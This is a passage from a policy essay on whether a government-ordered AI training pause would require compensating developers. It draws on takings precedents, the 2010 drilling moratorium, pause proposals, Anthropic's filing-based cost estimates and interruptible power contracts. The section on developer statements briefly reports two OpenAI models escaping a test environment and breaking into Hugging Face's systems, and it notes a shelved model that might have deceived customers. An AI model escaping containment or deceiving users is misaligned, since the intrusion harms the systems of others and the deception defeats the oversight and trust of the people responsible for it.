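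Justice John Harlan dissented, pointing out that this was the only wartime order to shut down a lawful, productive industry and that the owners had lost all profitable use of their mines. In his view, the government had wanted the miners discharged, and the order achieved this. He compared the case with *Pewee Coal* (1951), in which the Court required payment because the government had formally taken possession of a coal mine to prevent a strike. Harlan thought it absurd that the right to compensation should depend on whether officials had planted an American flag at the mine.

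His point about substance and form is persuasive, but few of the miners actually moved to copper mines, so the government got less from the closures than he suggested. The owners obeyed the order without a promise of payment. Wilful violation was a crime, and a large mine would have been hard to run in secret. The owners plainly thought the order unfair, since they pursued their claims for years after the war. A Senate committee took their side and called the order an "administrative error".

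### Thirty-two months at Lake Tahoe

The gold-mine ruling relied heavily on the war, but the Supreme Court later reached a similar result in peacetime. In the early 1980s, the agency that regulates land around Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, stopped most building on environmentally sensitive land for 32 months. It had missed its deadlines for a new land-use plan and wanted to prevent harmful construction until the plan was ready. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners sued about two months after the agency adopted its plan.

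The owners argued that they had lost all use of their land for 32 months, so the total-loss rule should apply to that period. Six of the nine justices disagreed. They held that a court must consider the whole life of the property, including the years after the ban. Suppose a building plot is worth $100,000 today and its owner has to wait 32 months to build. At 6% interest, the right to build after the wait is worth about $86,000 now, so the owner has lost about 14% of the plot's value rather than all of it.

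Under the majority's ruling, a moratorium can still be a taking, but courts must decide by weighing the three *Penn Central* factors. The majority added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism". The Environmental Law Institute's *Supreme Court Bolsters Land-Use Planning in Historic Property Rights Case* (2002) called the decision a major blow to property rights advocates. But the landowners had relied on the total-loss rule and had not appealed a lower court's finding against them under *Penn Central*, so the justices never decided whether 32 months was too long under that test.

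### Pandemic closures

In the spring of 2020, state and local governments closed restaurants, gyms and many other businesses to slow the spread of COVID-19. Most owners who claimed compensation lost. In *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf*, decided that April, Pennsylvania's highest court cited the Lake Tahoe case and held that the governor's closure order was temporary and therefore not a taking. In 2022, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by a tanning salon that the city of Columbus, Mississippi, had closed for seven weeks.

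Landlords had more success against a federal ban on evicting tenants who could not pay their rent. In 2024 the Federal Circuit, an appeals court that hears many claims against the government, let their case go ahead because the ban had forced them to let people occupy their property. The restaurants may have lost a larger share of their income, but they had not been forced to let anyone occupy their property.

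Many closed businesses still got public money because Congress chose to provide it. The Paycheck Protection Program lent small businesses about $800 billion, most of which they never had to repay, and firms that had stayed open could borrow too. The courts' refusals therefore show little about how owners behave when they bear the whole loss of a halt.

### The drilling moratorium of 2010

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill. On 28 May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. The order covered 33 wells that already had permits, but existing wells could keep producing. An AI pause would be similar in this respect if it stopped developers from training new models but let them sell the ones they have.

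The government offered the affected companies no compensation. In September 2010, the Department of Commerce published *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium*, a report by several federal agencies. It estimated a $1.8 billion fall in drilling operators' spending over six months. Much of this was income their suppliers lost.

Hornbeck Offshore Services, a supplier whose vessels served the rigs, sued on 7 June, and other vessel operators and shipyards soon joined. Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium on 22 June, 25 days after Salazar announced it.

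### Why the government lost in court

The companies did not ask for compensation. They argued that the order was arbitrary, and Feldman agreed that they would probably prove it. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (E.D. La. 2010), he objected that Salazar had not explained why one rig's failure made all the others dangerous. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked. Salazar's safety report discussed the risks of drilling below 1,000 feet, but the order applied from 500 feet. Salazar also had not considered stopping only the rigs that failed to meet new safety rules.

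The report's summary also implied that seven outside experts had approved its recommendations. Five of them and three other experts publicly rejected the blanket moratorium. They had expected a narrower one, and officials had added the blanket version after the experts' final review. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) criticised Feldman for ignoring the emergency and paying little attention to Congress's wish that officials suspend dangerous drilling. The criticism is fair because oil was still pouring into the Gulf, but the misleading summary had given Feldman good reason to distrust the department.

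To get an injunction blocking a halt before trial, a company has to show, among other things, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and a loss that money can repair later does not normally count. Feldman found such harm because the companies were losing contracts and the damage would spread through the region as rigs left and jobs disappeared. If the law had guaranteed prompt and full compensation, the government could have argued that the companies did not need an injunction. But that argument would not have worked against Hornbeck, a supplier, if only the rigs' operators were compensated.

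Later events suggest that poor reasoning hurt the first moratorium more than the lack of payment did. On 8 July the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals refused to suspend the injunction, because there was no sign that drilling was about to restart. The suppliers had won, but the oil companies that hired the rigs had not gone back to drilling, probably because they expected another order. Salazar issued it on 12 July. According to *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), the new order defined the affected rigs by their equipment instead of by water depth. Its stated purposes were to improve safety rules, develop ways of containing a runaway well, and avoid a second spill while the first was using all the available response equipment. The halt could end early if the department resolved these problems.

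The second order offered no compensation either, but it remained in force until the department lifted it early, on 12 October. As a result, the courts never fully tested the new reasons for it. Feldman later held the department in contempt for evading his injunction, but the Fifth Circuit overturned that finding in 2012.

### BP's fund for rig workers

The only special money for idled rig workers came from BP. On 30 July 2010, the company announced a $100 million fund for them, separate from its $20 billion fund for victims of the spill (Driver, 2010, *BP to set aside $100 million for unemployed rig workers*). The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on BP's Contribution to Unemployed Rig Workers* called the money a "voluntary contribution".

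About 9,000 people worked on the affected rigs, so the fund could have paid them an average of about $11,000 each. Very few applied. With nine days left in the first round, only 356 people had applied, Claims Journal (2010) reported. The charity running the fund received 624 applications, of which 343 were complete, according to the final figures in the Baton Rouge Area Foundation's *Annual Report 2010* (2010). It rejected nine of those and paid the other 334 applicants an average of $15,914, or $5.3 million in total.

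A second round was open to people who supported the rigs, such as the crews of supply boats. About $80 million remained after both rounds, and the Baton Rouge Area Foundation's *Annual Report 2011* (2011) says the charity was giving it to non-profit groups on the Gulf Coast.

Most rig workers had kept their jobs, because drilling companies expected to drill again within months and needed experienced crews, whom they used to improve the rigs in the meantime. The federal agencies estimated that average employment on the rigs fell by about 2,000 during the moratorium, so the first round covered roughly one in six of those jobs. Some of the other workers may have found work elsewhere, and some may not have known about the fund or been able to complete the application. Canada's cod programme, by contrast, attracted far more people than officials expected. Unlike the rig owners, nobody in the cod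 fishery knew when work would resume.

BP's payment did not help the companies that had sued. Some firms later tried to recover their moratorium losses from BP, but a federal judge dismissed test cases in 2016. He held that the losses came from the government's concern about other wells, not from the oil BP had spilled. A company whose AI model triggered a general pause might likewise owe its competitors nothing, unless the pause law made it liable.

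### Applying the law to a training pause

A standby AI pause that stopped only new training would probably not require payment if it lasted a year or two. Chips that train models can also run existing ones for customers. Suppose a data centre would have earned $10 billion over the next three years, $4 billion of it from models its owner has yet to train. Losing that $4 billion would be a 40% loss, far less than the Los Angeles brickyard's. The loss could be smaller if customers used existing models more because no new ones were available.

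Developers would also struggle to show that they had expected no interference. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Senate that the government should license the most capable AI models and be able to withdraw a licence. Large technology companies warn investors in their annual reports that new AI rules could restrict their products. A pause law would be an even clearer warning to anyone who built a data centre after it passed. Even that warning might not defeat every claim, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that an owner can sometimes challenge a restriction that already existed when they bought the property.

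The government might also rely on an emergency exception, which allows it to destroy property without payment when danger is imminent. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court applied the exception to oil depots in Manila that the US Army had blown up as Japanese forces approached. Deleting a model that someone was about to use to release a pathogen might qualify. A two-year ban on training by every developer would be much harder to defend this way, because a measure that lasts for years looks more like ordinary policy than a response to an emergency.

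Suppliers would have an even weaker claim than developers. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steelmaker's whole output, which made a customer's valuable purchase contract useless. The Supreme Court decided in 1923 that the government had taken the steel but not the contract. A court would probably decide the same way if a construction firm lost an order for a data centre because of a pause.

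### Shutdown, disclosure and seizure

A government that wanted to control AI could go much further than stopping new training, and the law treats the stronger measures differently.

| Measure | What the developer would keep | Closest cases | Would the government probably have to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on new training | Existing models, chips and secrets | Gold mines, Lake Tahoe | No, if the pause is fairly short |
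| Shutdown of models in use | Chips and secrets, but no income from those models | Gold mines, *Mugler* | Uncertain; less likely if the models are dangerous |
| Publication of trade secrets | The model, but not its secrecy | *Monsanto*, *Philip Morris* | Quite possibly |
| Seizure of shares | Only the remaining shares | *Loretto* | Yes |

A shutdown would hurt AI firms more than a training pause because it would also stop sales of existing models. TikTok raised a similar complaint about a 2024 law that required its Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. In December 2024, a federal appeals court rejected TikTok's takings claim, partly because the owner could still sell the app. The owner of an AI model too dangerous for anyone to run could not sell it, but the danger would strengthen the government's case.

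Disclosure can destroy another kind of property, the trade secret. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. Musser argues that copyright probably does not protect weights because a mathematical process produces them. Developers therefore rely on trade secret law, which protects information only while it remains secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides during a period when the law guaranteed secrecy for such data. The agency could not later use the data to approve competitors' products without compensating Monsanto.

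A training pause would leave the weights secret. Inspectors might need to examine the weights, but the developer would lose little if the inspectors kept them confidential. Publishing the weights would let any competitor with enough chips run the model. Musser suggests that a licensing law could reduce the risk of a compensation claim by not promising secrecy. Some scholars reply that the government can't make a company give up its property rights in return for a licence.

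Seizing shares would be the clearest taking. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government acquire half the stock of the major AI companies through what he called a one-time tax. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* argues that calling it a tax makes no difference, because the government would be confiscating property and the control that comes with it. The article is hostile to the whole plan, but its legal argument is strong, because taking half a company surely requires payment if putting a cable box on someone's roof does.

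### The case that a long pause is a taking

A developer would have its best chance of winning compensation if a pause lasted for many years or had no end date. The Lake Tahoe majority could treat the owners' loss as partial because land is still there when a ban ends. AI hardware and models lose value much faster. If a chip has a useful life of five years, a 32-month pause takes up more than half of it. A half-trained model might be worthless by the time work could resume. Using the chips to serve customers would reduce the loss, but a start-up that only trained models and had no product might have no customers.

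The developer could also argue that calling a halt temporary should not settle whether the government owes compensation. Chief Justice William Rehnquist made this argument in his dissent from the Lake Tahoe decision (Rehnquist 2002, *Supreme Court Dissenting Opinion III*). He agreed that owners must accept ordinary delays before officials make a final decision about land. But he counted almost six years without building at Lake Tahoe, including time under a court order, while the supposedly permanent ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two. A pause that ended only when researchers solved a difficult safety problem could easily last longer than both.

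Harlan's dissent in the gold-mine case would help the developer too. He distinguished price controls and other rules that affected the whole country from an order aimed at a small group of companies. A frontier AI pause might apply to fewer than ten companies. If the government also hoped that their researchers would move to safety work, it would be using the halt to obtain labour, as Harlan thought it had done with the miners. Because the pause would come in peacetime, the companies' sacrifice would also look larger than it would during a war.

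Government encouragement would strengthen the claim further. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that urged companies to build data centres quickly. A developer that had followed this advice could argue that it invested partly in reliance on government policy. That would make its expectations look more reasonable under *Penn Central*, although encouragement is not a promise that a later government will never intervene.

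These arguments might persuade a court to award compensation for a pause of five years or more, particularly to a company that had done nothing wrong and could not use its property for anything else. They are weaker for a large developer that keeps selling its existing models. The gold mines' claim for compensation failed even though they had lost all their income for more than two years.

### A built-in procedure for compensation

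AI companies are already making takings claims. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop a California law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that the law threatened any trade secrets, and xAI appealed.

Musser recommends that laws of this kind include a procedure for claiming compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have forced tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients but provided no way to compensate them. The pesticide law in *Monsanto*, by contrast, sent companies to arbitration to establish what their data was worth, and the Supreme Court allowed that system to operate. Musser concludes that arbitration makes a court less likely to strike down the whole law or change the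 amount an arbitrator awards.

Musser's argument concerns disclosure rules and applies only partly to a pause. Companies can already sue the federal government for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, and judges do not normally block a taking if the owner can get paid afterwards. A special compensation procedure would therefore add less to a federal pause law than to a state law without such a route. It could still make payment faster and more predictable, for example by setting a formula for the value of idle chips. The law could specify that filing a claim does not suspend the pause, and that being allowed to use the procedure does not entitle a company to compensation.

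Such a procedure would not protect the government from the kind of lawsuit Hornbeck won. If a pause law lets an agency decide when the danger is great enough to order a halt, the agency will have to explain its decision, and a developer can ask a judge to overturn it as arbitrary. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) identifies other legal risks that money doesn't remove. An agency may lack the authority to restrict AI unless Congress passes a new law, and a ban on publishing research may violate freedom of speech. The agency would therefore need clear powers and a well-documented reason for the halt, even if it offered to pay every developer in full.

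## What an AI pause would cost and who would bear it

American courts would probably not make the government compensate firms for a short pause on AI training, so whoever lost money would bear the loss unless a legislature decided otherwise. The loss would depend mainly on how long the pause lasted and whether developers could keep selling their existing models. Current proposals differ widely on both.

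### Pauses that let companies keep selling

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier*. Its simplest option is a temporary pause, during which developers would have to use all their compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models) to serve outside customers. Any chips that customers didn't need would stand idle. Developers would keep their revenue, existing models and secrets, but they couldn't train anything better. The group thinks the US government could order this with almost no preparation.

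Another of its options is looser, and would require a developer to use perhaps 70% of its compute for customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving 5% for making its models more capable. This would be a big change for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It used less than a third of its compute to serve customers in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). It would have to more than double the amount it sells, or cut prices until customers wanted the extra capacity.

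*AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan for an international slowdown, would also make all AI research public. Developers would lose trade secrets as well as time, and American courts might well treat the forced disclosure as a taking of property.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, wants a much longer halt, possibly lasting decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as many. MIRI's *Summary* adds that developers could not give an existing model more than 10^23 operations of further training, so they could sell their current models but do little to update them. The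 agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms and more efficient chips.

Owners would keep their chips. The website for If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book on superintelligence, has a similar draft treaty. According to its notes, large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, and run old models under monitoring. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. But under MIRI's agreement, a data centre would have to close if inspectors could not verify what its chips were doing.

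Neither the AI Futures Project's post nor MIRI's summary of its fifteen articles proposes compensation for halted firms. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but argue that the danger justifies them. The AI Futures Project lists taxes and subsidies as possible ways to influence developers but doesn't develop the idea. The closest thing to compensation is a precedent MIRI cites, a centre that gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work after the Cold War, though it helped the researchers rather than their employers.

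Members of Congress have proposed other limits, none of which had become law by early December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported that month that the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If the government refused, the developer would already have paid for training, an expense it would have avoided under a ban on training. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. Makers of any models already on sale with those traits would face a shutdown rather than a pause.

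In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic’s Biggest Competitive Advantage Just Became a Huge Liability* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off access much more broadly to be sure of complying. The suspension lasted several weeks, yet Anthropic's revenue rose by almost half between the second quarter and the third. Because the order covered only two models, this partial shutdown is a poor guide to the cost of shutting down all models.

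### What developers say about pausing

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause on its own if it could no longer develop its models safely, but it dropped the commitment in February 2026. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". In June the company said everyone would benefit if frontier development could be slowed or halted for a time, R&D World reported. It wanted the leading developers to coordinate any slowdown, and attached strict limits to the idea, according to a summary from Fudan University.

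On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the ability to pause rather than a pause itself.

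The signers mainly worried that AI systems would start designing their successors faster than people could understand or control them. Systems with goals their makers didn't intend might pass those goals on. The statement also followed an incident in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Experts told Nolan that the signers wanted government involvement because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less cautious rivals.

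Kaplan and the employees worried about rivals rather than about who would pay for idle chips. A rule that stopped every developer at once would address that worry even without compensation. But supporting tools for a possible pause costs a company very little, and its lawyers and shareholders might take a different view once an actual order stopped a training run the company had already paid for.

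OpenAI has shown that a developer will sometimes accept a delay at its own expense. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out in October, because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. But the gap was short, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI could also choose its own remedy and keep training, which a government pause would not allow. And it might have lost customers anyway if it had released a model that deceived them.

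### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing devoted about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks. The company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If such an incident led to a pause, the developer responsible might owe huge damages just as its research stopped.

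Investors have also had plenty of warning about government limits. In *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic said its stance on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) describes the company's warning that government actions could disrupt its business and reduce its revenue. Zhou (2026) adds in *The China Clause* that Anthropic expects tighter Western rules to help competitors in less regulated countries.

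People who buy the shares after reading all this could hardly claim to be surprised by a pause, but they might still underestimate how much it would hurt. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the filing (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) that the core business plan is to have AI take over the work of improving AI. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this, and a training pause would stop that work.

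### Estimating the loss for one developer

Anthropic's filing makes a rough estimate of the cost possible. The figures come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile that draws on an amendment of 2 November, and from news reports on the original filing. The estimate assumes a six-month halt that applies to every developer. The AI Futures Project thinks a pause by the United States alone could last at most about a year before China caught up, while Scher and colleagues estimate around six months.

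The assumptions are:

- Without a halt, Anthropic's revenue would stay at its third-quarter level of $17.0 billion, which comes to $33.9 billion over six months.
- Its bill for compute and infrastructure would stay at $9.9 billion a quarter, or $19.7 billion over six months.
- Of that compute, 30% serves customers ($5.9 billion) and 70% goes to research and training ($13.8 billion). In the first half of the year, serving customers cost $2.4 billion out of $8.9 billion, or 27%.
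- Anthropic could save $5 billion by letting short-term compute contracts lapse. It spent about $5 billion on such contracts in the third quarter, so this is half of what it would otherwise spend on them in six months.
- In a training pause, it could earn an extra $2 billion by selling customers some of the compute it no longer needs for research. This is a guess.
- Wages and other costs would be the same with or without a halt, and no customers would leave for good.

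A halted firm loses the profit it would have made. It also has sunk costs, which are money it has already spent or must pay even if it is halted. The table lists the two separately, in billions of dollars.

| | Training pause | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Lost profit: sales minus the compute that serves them | 0 | 28.0 |
| Sunk costs: compute it must pay for but can't use as planned | 13.8 | 19.7 |
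| Short-term compute it can stop renting | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Extra sales from spare compute | −2.0 | 0 |
| Loss over six months | 6.8 | 42.7 |

On these assumptions, a shutdown would cost Anthropic about six times as much as a training pause. Lost profit in the table is lost sales minus the cost of the compute used to produce them. Adding all $33.9 billion of lost sales to the whole compute bill would count $5.9 billion twice. Germany's Constitutional Court prohibited the same kind of double compensation for nuclear operators.

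Chip depreciation doesn't appear separately because Anthropic rents most of its compute, and the rent already covers the depreciation of the owner's chips. A developer that owns its chips would bear that cost itself. If it had $20 billion of chips that last five years, six months would use up a tenth of their life, or $2 billion, whether they ran or not. Anthropic may bear more of this cost itself in future. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company plans to set up its own data centres.

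### How much the answer could change

The estimate values lost research at the cost of its compute, but developers do research because they expect it to earn more than it costs. Suppose new models would have raised Anthropic's revenue by 20% a quarter, and a pause kept revenue flat for six months. Anthropic would lose $10.9 billion in sales, or about $9 billion after serving costs. It would also end the pause six months behind, so even if growth then resumed at the same rate, the total lost profit would reach about $25 billion within a year of the pause's start.

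A government that compensated Anthropic for that lost profit should not also pay for the unused research compute, since Anthropic would have had to buy the compute to earn the profit. The 20% figure may also be too high for a pause that stopped every developer. Sacra notes that customers move their work between developers as each releases a better model, so some of the growth Anthropic lost would have come from winning customers from rivals, who would also be paused.

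A later pause would also cost more. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion under purchase commitments and leases in the 12 months from October 2026, or about $35 billion every six months if the payments are spread evenly. Its sales were running at $80 billion a year by the end of October. On those figures, with the other assumptions unchanged, a six-month training pause would cost about $17 billion and a shutdown about $59 billion.

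These commitments make a training pause expensive. In the third quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million after spending roughly $6.9 billion on research compute. If it could have cancelled all that compute without penalty, it would have made an operating profit of more than $6 billion. A developer with flexible contracts could make a larger profit during a pause than before it, at least until customers lost interest in its ageing models.

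There are no comparable figures for the whole industry. If the other frontier developers together lost twice as much as Anthropic, a six-month training pause would cost them all about $20 billion and a shutdown about $130 billion. Even $20 billion is more than twice what Boeing owed its customers for the 2019 grounding of the 737 MAX.

Anthropic could survive either kind of halt for six months. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In a shutdown, it would owe about $35 billion for compute and at most $15 billion for everything else, so it would have more than $80 billion left.

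A halt lasting years, as MIRI wants, could leave Anthropic unable to pay for the computing capacity it has already ordered. Its existing commitments average about $116 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, and without new models to offer, its sales might stay at $80 billion a year. Anthropic would then have to renegotiate, or its suppliers and lenders would bear part of the loss.

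### Shareholders and staff

Shareholders could lose far more from a fall in a developer's share price than the developer loses during the pause. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, mostly because of what they expected future models to earn. If a six-month training pause reduced that value by only 10%, shareholders would lose $96.5 billion on paper, about 14 times the $6.8 billion in the table. They might recover much of this when training resumed. A government that promised shareholders full compensation would have to decide whether to cover the fall in share price or only the cost of idle compute.

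Staff who own shares would lose money too, but how much would depend on when they got them. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell $5 billion to $6 billion of stock at a price that valued the company at about $350 billion. By May the share price had more than doubled. Someone who kept stock worth $1 million in February would have had about $2.4 million in May, and would still have about $1.4 million after a 40% fall. An employee who received the same number of shares at the May price would have lost almost $1 million.

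AI company employees have far more savings than the Canadian fishers who lost their work when the cod fishery closed. But they can't easily move to a competitor if every competitor has to stop too, and under MIRI's agreement, governments might bar them from their speciality for decades. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research, so paying their salaries while they retrained would cost little compared with compensating the companies. Many employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" presumably own shares that would lose value in a pause, which makes their support more credible, though they weren't endorsing a particular halt.

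### Cloud companies, chip makers and lenders

The cloud companies that rent compute to Anthropic would be well protected from losses early in a pause. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic must pay for much of its capacity however little it uses, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic would therefore bear most of the loss from a short halt.

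Some suppliers have weaker contracts. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for a data centre in Memphis, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to Your AI Reference (2026), which cites CNBC. If Anthropic gave notice on the first day of a six-month pause, it would pay $3.75 billion for the first three months. SpaceX would lose the same amount over the next three months unless it found another tenant, and few would be available if the pause covered the whole industry.

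Google invests in Anthropic, rents compute to it and competes with it. During a training pause, Google would still collect rent from Anthropic, but its own researchers would have to stop training models and its stake in Anthropic might lose value.

Cancelled orders would hurt chip makers more than idle chips would. Goldman Sachs expects the industry to spend $7.6 trillion on compute, data centres and power from 2026 to 2031, according to R&D World. That averages about $630 billion every six months. If a pause made buyers postpone a tenth of six months' spending, suppliers would have $63 billion less in orders until buyers resumed, though they would lose only the profit on those orders. Under the AI Futures Project's pause, they might get the orders back within a year. MIRI's agreement would also restrict research on more efficient chips and close any chip factory that refused monitoring.

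Lenders lose money when a developer stops paying for chips they financed. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported chip-lease deal in June with about $31 billion of senior notes and $4.5 billion of junior notes, though nobody had publicly confirmed that it had closed. If Anthropic defaulted and the chips sold for $30 billion, the lenders would be $5.5 billion short. In a standard arrangement, the junior lenders would lose all $4.5 billion they were owed and the senior lenders would lose the remaining $1 billion. Broadcom, the chip company involved, had reportedly agreed to cover part of any shortfall in the chips' value for the senior lenders. Anthropic has so much cash that it is unlikely to default during a six-month pause. A start-up with one product and a large loan might default much sooner.

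### Customers

A training pause could help customers for a while. If developers had to use all their compute for outside customers, they would have far more of it to sell and would probably cut prices or raise usage limits. But customers would have to wait for better models, which matters most to firms whose plans depend on them. Customers might also miss the price cuts that competition brings. Anthropic estimated that lower prices reduced its revenue, and so saved its customers, about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

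A shutdown would badly hurt Anthropic's customers. More than 11,900 of them each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the year to September. Together they accounted for three quarters of its revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers accounted for the rest. A software company that pays Anthropic $1 million a year may earn $5 million from a product that won't work without Claude, so it would lose much more than it saved in fees. The $42.7 billion estimate excludes that loss. If only American developers had to shut down, many customers would switch to Chinese models that they can download and run themselves.

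## Promising AI companies payment in advance

A training pause would leave AI developers with large computing bills, and a government could promise in advance to cover part of them. Some electricity companies have a similar arrangement, on a smaller scale, with factories they need to stop when power runs short. Under an interruptible power contract, the customer receives a standing fee and must cut its consumption whenever the company tells it to.

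### Fee, call, test and penalty

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, offers these contracts to businesses that can cut at least 100 kilowatts. PG&E's *Base Interruptible Program* sets out the terms for 2024. Each customer agrees to reduce its consumption during a call to a level it chooses, which can be no more than 85% of its highest demand. PG&E pays the customer between $9.50 and $14.80 a month for every kilowatt it has promised to cut, even if no call comes. The fee is higher in summer, for larger cuts, and for customers that accept 15 minutes' notice instead of 30.

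A factory that promises to cut 1,500 kW at 30 minutes' notice earns $10.50 per kW in each of the six winter months and $13.50 in each of the six summer months, or $216,000 a year. PG&E can interrupt it for at most six hours a day, ten times a month and 180 hours a year. During a call, the factory owes $6 for every kilowatt-hour it uses above the agreed level. Ignoring one six-hour call completely would cost it 1,500 × 6 × $6 = $54,000, so ignoring four would cost it the whole year's fee.

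PG&E verifies its customers' promises to cut consumption. Applicants have to show that they can make the promised reduction, their meters record consumption every 15 minutes, and the utility tests them by asking for a cut. Customers who find the arrangement a nuisance can leave each November.

Real calls are rare. CPUC's *Resolution E-5451* (2026), a draft decision by California's utility regulator, counts only two since 2023, and one went to just 35 of the 190 customers. The budget for fees is $43.2 million a year, or about $227,000 per customer. PG&E had asked to raise the summer fees by 10%, partly because a few customers were thinking of leaving. The draft rejects the increase because the risk of a call seems to be falling.

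### Data centres that agree to be cut off

AI companies have started signing similar contracts. The American Public Power Association reported that Google reduced the power its machine-learning work used in Omaha during three periods of grid strain in 2024, and that in August 2025 it announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority. Terrell (2026), in *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*, puts the total at one gigawatt, after further contracts with Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy.

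Google may care more about speed than about fees. Terrell, who runs the company's advanced energy work, writes that the contracts help new data centres connect to local grids sooner. He also warns that data centres have limited flexibility and that only some sites will offer it. Bisnow noted in 2025 that Google had given few details of the financial terms, so it is unclear whether the utilities pay Google a fee similar to PG&E's.

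Texas uses both payment and compulsion to reduce electricity use. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, requires large, non-critical users such as data centres to accept power cuts when the grid operator has to shed load, according to Utility Dive. It also sets up a voluntary programme in which the operator buys reductions in demand from users of 75 megawatts or more.

Some data centres can't join any paid programme. In July 2026 the state's utility commission ruled on a planned 260-megawatt AI data centre that involves Google and would share a grid connection with a wind farm. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026) explains that the site must disconnect completely within 30 minutes in an emergency, without compensation. The developers objected that sudden shutdowns could damage servers and lose data, but the commission treated this as a commercial risk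 they had accepted in return for faster access to the grid. The duty also applies to anyone who later buys the site.

These contracts are a useful model for an AI pause, but PG&E can interrupt a customer for about 2% of the year, while a six-month pause would take up half of it. PG&E's customers also sign up voluntarily. A voluntary pause would leave the least cautious developer free to carry on, so the law would have to bind every frontier developer, including those that declined the payment.

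### Four ways to pay AI developers

The table sets out four possible designs. In each, a law passed beforehand gives the government power to halt frontier training and promises the companies payment.

| Design | Who pays | What triggers payment | What it excludes | What forfeits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing fee | Taxpayers | Each year in which a developer passes a shutdown drill | Chips that serve customers | Failing a drill, hiding a dangerous test result, or training during a pause |
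| Fixed indemnity for sunk costs | A levy on frontier developers, with a government loan if the fund runs short | Each month of an ordered pause | Lost profit, falls in share price, and contracts signed after a cut-off date | Hiding a dangerous test result, or training during a pause |
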